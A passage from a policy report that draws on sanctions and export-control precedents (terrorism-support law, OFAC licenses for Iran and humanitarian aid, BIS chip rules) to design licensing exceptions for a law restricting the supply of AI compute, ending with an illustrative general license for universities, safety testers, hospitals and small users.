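Section 2339B(j) also allows case-by-case approval. Nobody can be prosecuted for providing personnel, training or expert advice to a listed group if the Secretary of State approved it and the Attorney General agreed. The Secretary can't approve support that may be used for terrorist activity. The provision doesn't cover equipment or other services, so a compute law that copied it would let officials approve an engineer's advice but not the machines she needed. Courts can't fill such gaps. The Charity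 & Security Network points out that even a victory for the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* would not have created a humanitarian exemption, which only Congress could add.

IEEPA exempts informational materials and donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering. Virgil Griffith relied on the exemption for informational materials. The president can override the exemption for donations if they would seriously impair his response to an emergency, as President Bush did in his September 2001 order on terrorism.

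These exceptions are a poor model for compute because chips can be reused for other purposes. Insulin has one main use and the patient uses it up, while a chip that analyzes medical scans can train a language model later the same day.

### What Iran General License D-2 allows

OFAC's closest precedent for licensing cloud services is Iran General License D-2, which it issued in September 2022 as Iran's government restricted internet access during mass protests. Its main conditions concerned:

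- **The service.** It had to support communication over the internet, such as email, social media, video calls, online learning or automated translation. Cloud services qualified if they supported these activities or anything else that the Iran rules allowed.
- **The customer.** The supplier could not know, or have reason to know, that the service was for the Iranian government, apart from free services open to the public. Most other blocked parties were also excluded.
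- **Commercial use.** The license did not cover hosting websites for businesses in Iran or providing commercial-grade internet connections.
- **Other laws.** It did not authorize anything that required a license under part 744 of the EAR.

OFAC also let a cloud firm use the license when its foreign customer served people in Iran, provided the firm checked the customer's activity against information it had in the ordinary course of business. That duty is manageable, but the check would miss a barred project that the customer had hidden from the firm.

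Users can also describe their work to fit the list of services. A laboratory in Tehran could rent 1,000 H100s and call its language model a translation tool, and its supplier could at least argue that the license applied. The condition on other laws would now probably defeat that argument if the chips were outside the United States, because section 744.24 belongs to part 744, Iran is a D:5 country and the cluster exceeds 12 million TPP. A general license for compute should likewise combine a description of the work with a limit on size, which the supplier can measure.

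### The humanitarian licenses of December 2022

On December 9, 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining. Under the resolution, UN asset freezes do not apply to funds, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid and other support for basic human needs. The exemption covers UN bodies, international organizations, certain humanitarian groups and their partners. Aid providers must make reasonable efforts to keep sanctioned parties from benefiting.

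Later that month OFAC added or revised general licenses across many US sanctions programs. They cover the official business of the US government, the work of certain international organizations, specified projects by nongovernmental organizations, and food, medicine and medical devices for personal use. The license for nongovernmental organizations has several conditions:

- The organization itself can't be a blocked party.
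- The project must be of a listed type, such as disaster relief, education, environmental protection or peacebuilding.
- The transaction must be ordinarily incident and necessary to the project.
- The organization can't knowingly send money to a blocked party, except for things like taxes, import duties, permits and public utilities.

The last condition reflects the fact that in some places an aid group can't work without paying local authorities. A compute law might need a similar allowance, for example to let a landlord keep cooling a barred project's machines while the government decides what to do with them.

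OFAC's licenses waive OFAC's own rules but don't change section 2339B. An aid group that pays a fee to a listed terrorist organization may have OFAC's permission and still worry about prosecution. Congress should avoid this problem for compute by providing that one license protects the supplier under every law that forbids the transaction.

### Why firms refuse transactions that the law allows

A license permits a bank or cloud firm to serve a customer but doesn't require it to. GAO's *Humanitarian Assistance* (2018) examined 18 US-funded aid projects in places such as Syria and Somalia. The organizations running seven of them reported trouble with banks, including delayed or refused transfers, and 15 of the 18 had faced such trouble somewhere in their work in the previous five years. Only one said the trouble had harmed the project GAO selected. The sample was small, and some of the refusals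 probably resulted from the anti-money-laundering checks described earlier.

In *Maximum Pressure* (2019), Human Rights Watch found that banks and companies were refusing exempt sales of medicine and medical equipment to Iran because they feared US penalties. Its evidence, largely interviews and documents, can show that firms refused these sales but can't separate the effect of the refusals on patients from the effect of Iran's other economic problems.

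The refusals make financial sense. Suppose a bank earns $50 on a transfer for an aid group and misreads one condition of the license. The maximum civil penalty would equal its earnings on thousands of transfers:

$377,700 ÷ $50 = 7,554

Technology companies have behaved similarly. In December 2018, Slack, a workplace messaging service, closed the accounts of some people who had only visited Iran, and then apologized. GitHub, which stores software code online, restricted developers in Iran in 2019. It restored full service in January 2021 under a specific license, after about two years of discussions with OFAC. An earlier version of General License D-2 had allowed many communications services since 2013, but GitHub evidently wanted an answer about its own service. Unlike a large company, a university with a one-year research grant can't wait two years for a license.

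General license D-2 and the humanitarian licenses partly addressed this problem by covering more activities, but firms still had to interpret the conditions at their own risk. A compute law could protect a supplier that reasonably relied on a general license and kept the required records, even if the customer had lied. It should also set a deadline for the agency to decide applications for specific licenses, and let existing service continue at its current size while the agency considers renewal.

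### The exclusion for recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already exempts one kind of computing from section 744.24. A supplier doesn't need a license if the D:5 customers use the chips only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products, videos or other content to users. BIS reasoned that these systems don't pose the same national security threat. Holland & Knight quotes the definition, which requires a system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest content based on information such as users' past behavior.

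The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS online. The instructions, which BIS warns may change, are on its page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The report puts the claim on record, which makes a later lie easier to prove. But an exporter that sells servers to a data center may be repeating what the data center heard from its customer.

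It is unclear which modern recommender systems the exclusion covers. According to WilmerHale, it does not cover any system designed or used to generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a stricter limit, under which systems that incorporate generative models do not qualify. A shopping site that uses a language model to read product descriptions but shows customers only a ranked list might therefore qualify under WilmerHale's description but not under the stricter one.

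The word "exclusively" is strict on paper but difficult to check. Suppose the reseller in the running example claims that its client is a video site, and the 1,000 chips rank videos for 16 hours a day and train a forbidden model for the other eight. Over 180 days the training would receive:

1,000 chips × 8 hours × 180 days = 1,440,000 chip-hours

A customer who used a third of its rental to run a barred project every night would get the same monthly invoice from the cloud firm as an honest customer. The sudden nightly change in how the chips communicate might reveal the project, but only to someone looking for it. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing that serves customers from D:5 countries (those under a US arms embargo) from the rest. Using separate machines would also make such a change easier to notice.

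BIS's new license requirement for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has a different exclusion. It exempts recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if the supplier reports the parties, quantities and processing performance every month, according to Legal 500. BIS can check where a recipient is based more easily than why it wants the chips. However, American ownership doesn't guarantee that a recipient's customers are lawful, and WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 still applies to data centers that US companies operate.

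### The conditions for selling H200s to China

Specific licenses can impose more detailed conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces the presumption of denial, so its parent in Beijing may have a better chance of getting the same chip.

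To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify or document that:

- the chips are below set limits on processing performance and memory speed;
- the sales won't delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them;
- the computing power exported to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received in the same product;
- the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons uses, or for parties on certain restricted lists, and such parties won't get remote access;
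- the buyer has customer checks and physical security, which the exporter must describe;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, though it can test a sample of the chips.

The supply conditions protect American customers from shortages and do little to control how a Chinese buyer uses its chips. The laboratory test confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, but it can't show how anyone will use the chip after installation.

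The conditions on remote access are a more useful model for a supply crime. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies with parent companies there. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer or its customers won't transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. A compute license should likewise restrict transfers of the finished model, because a cloud firm could comply with a ban on renting to a barred project and still let a permitted customer train a model for it.

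All of this depends on information from a buyer in China. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but its inspectors can't easily examine a Chinese data center's login records. The published conditions don't set a date for updating the list of remote users, although BIS could set one in an individual license.

BIS expects the policy to produce about 100 more license applications a year. An agency can probably review that many large hardware sales one by one, but it could not review every cloud customer that way, which is the practical reason for general licenses. BIS has used similar permissions for chips before. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2024) described two license exceptions for specified chips, one that required the exporter to notify BIS and another, mostly for less restricted destinations, that did not.

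### Permission by guidance

BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries gave a looser kind of permission, letting "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using their chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when it would issue further guidance.

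The permission is a weak basis for a long contract, since BIS can end it at any time and an operator can't be sure that it qualifies. Informal permissions can also have doubtful legal force. Rosenbaum and Levitt report that in May 2026 GAO examined BIS's earlier announcement that it would not enforce the January 2025 chip rule. GAO concluded that this policy could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. A compute regulator should put temporary permissions in a general license that defines what it covers and when it ends, so that a lender or hospital can tell whether the service is lawful.

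### A general license for compute

Which exceptions a compute law needs depends on the ban. If the law forbids supplying only a few listed projects, universities and hospitals need no license because nobody has barred them. They would need one if Congress required permission for all large rentals, or for all rentals to certain countries. The following wording, written for illustration, assumes a ban of that broader kind:

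> A supplier that has verified the end user may provide compute without a specific license for:
> (a) research by an accredited university, up to 500,000 chip-hours a year;
> (b) safety testing by an organization with no financial stake in the model's developer;
> (c) patient care or medical research by a licensed hospital or drug maker; or
> (d) any work using no more than 64 linked chips and 10,000 chip-hours per user a year.
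> This license does not cover supply to or for a barred project. The user may not resell the compute or transfer a model trained with it to a barred project.

The license excludes barred projects even when their work is harmless, because a project that rents chips for harmless work can use its own chips for forbidden training. If patients depended on a barred project's software, the agency could issue a specific license allowing another company to take over the service.

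**Academic research.** A university's name is weak evidence of what its researchers are doing. The customer in the Cadence case was itself a university, and the buyer in the MilliporeSigma case pretended to be ordering for a university laboratory. The university should therefore sign the contract itself and name the researchers. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, the annual limit of 500,000 chip-hours provides:

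500,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 7 percent of the assumed 10²⁵ limit on unlicensed training, so a project would need 14 cooperating universities to reach the limit in a year. Some honest research needs more, and the universities doing it would have to apply for a specific license.

**Safety testing.** Testers sometimes train a model further to find out what it could do if misused, which can leave them with a more dangerous copy. A developer could also set up a "testing" company to continue its own work. BIS's rules for laboratories that test H200s offer a useful safeguard, because they bar a laboratory from having a stake in any party to the sale and let BIS revoke its qualification at any time. A compute license should also limit further training and require testers to secure or delete their copies. Testing a barred project's own model would better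 suit a specific license, because the government would want to decide who held the model and where.

**Medical work.** Hospitals need a quick answer because interrupting their service could hurt patients. But a hospital that rents 200 chips and uses them ten hours a day leaves them idle for the other 14, and over a year the idle time adds up to:

200 chips × 14 hours × 365 days = 1,022,000 chip-hours

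The draft's most serious weakness is that it doesn't limit medical use. A hospital employee who secretly sold the hospital's computing time to a barred project could supply almost a quarter of the computing in the running example. Congress could leave computing for patient care unlimited, cap it for research, and require the cloud firm to ask about heavy use outside the hospital's normal pattern.

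**Small jobs.** This exception would help the most people, since it covers start-ups and students without asking what they are working on. It should still be much smaller than the exemption in the unenforced January 2025 rule, which WilmerHale says allowed low-volume exports of more than twice section 744.24's limit. That is over 1,500 H100s, more than the whole cluster in the running example. Under the draft, a barred project would need 432 false customers to obtain the same number of chip-hours:

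4,320,000 ÷ 10,000 = 432

The limit must apply to each user across all cloud firms, or a barred project could use the same identity at every firm. The firms would have to report small customers' chip-hours to a shared government register, which could total them without collecting information about the customers' work. Even then, a well-funded project might be able to get 432 stolen identities, but the 64-chip limit would keep it from linking the accounts into one fast cluster.
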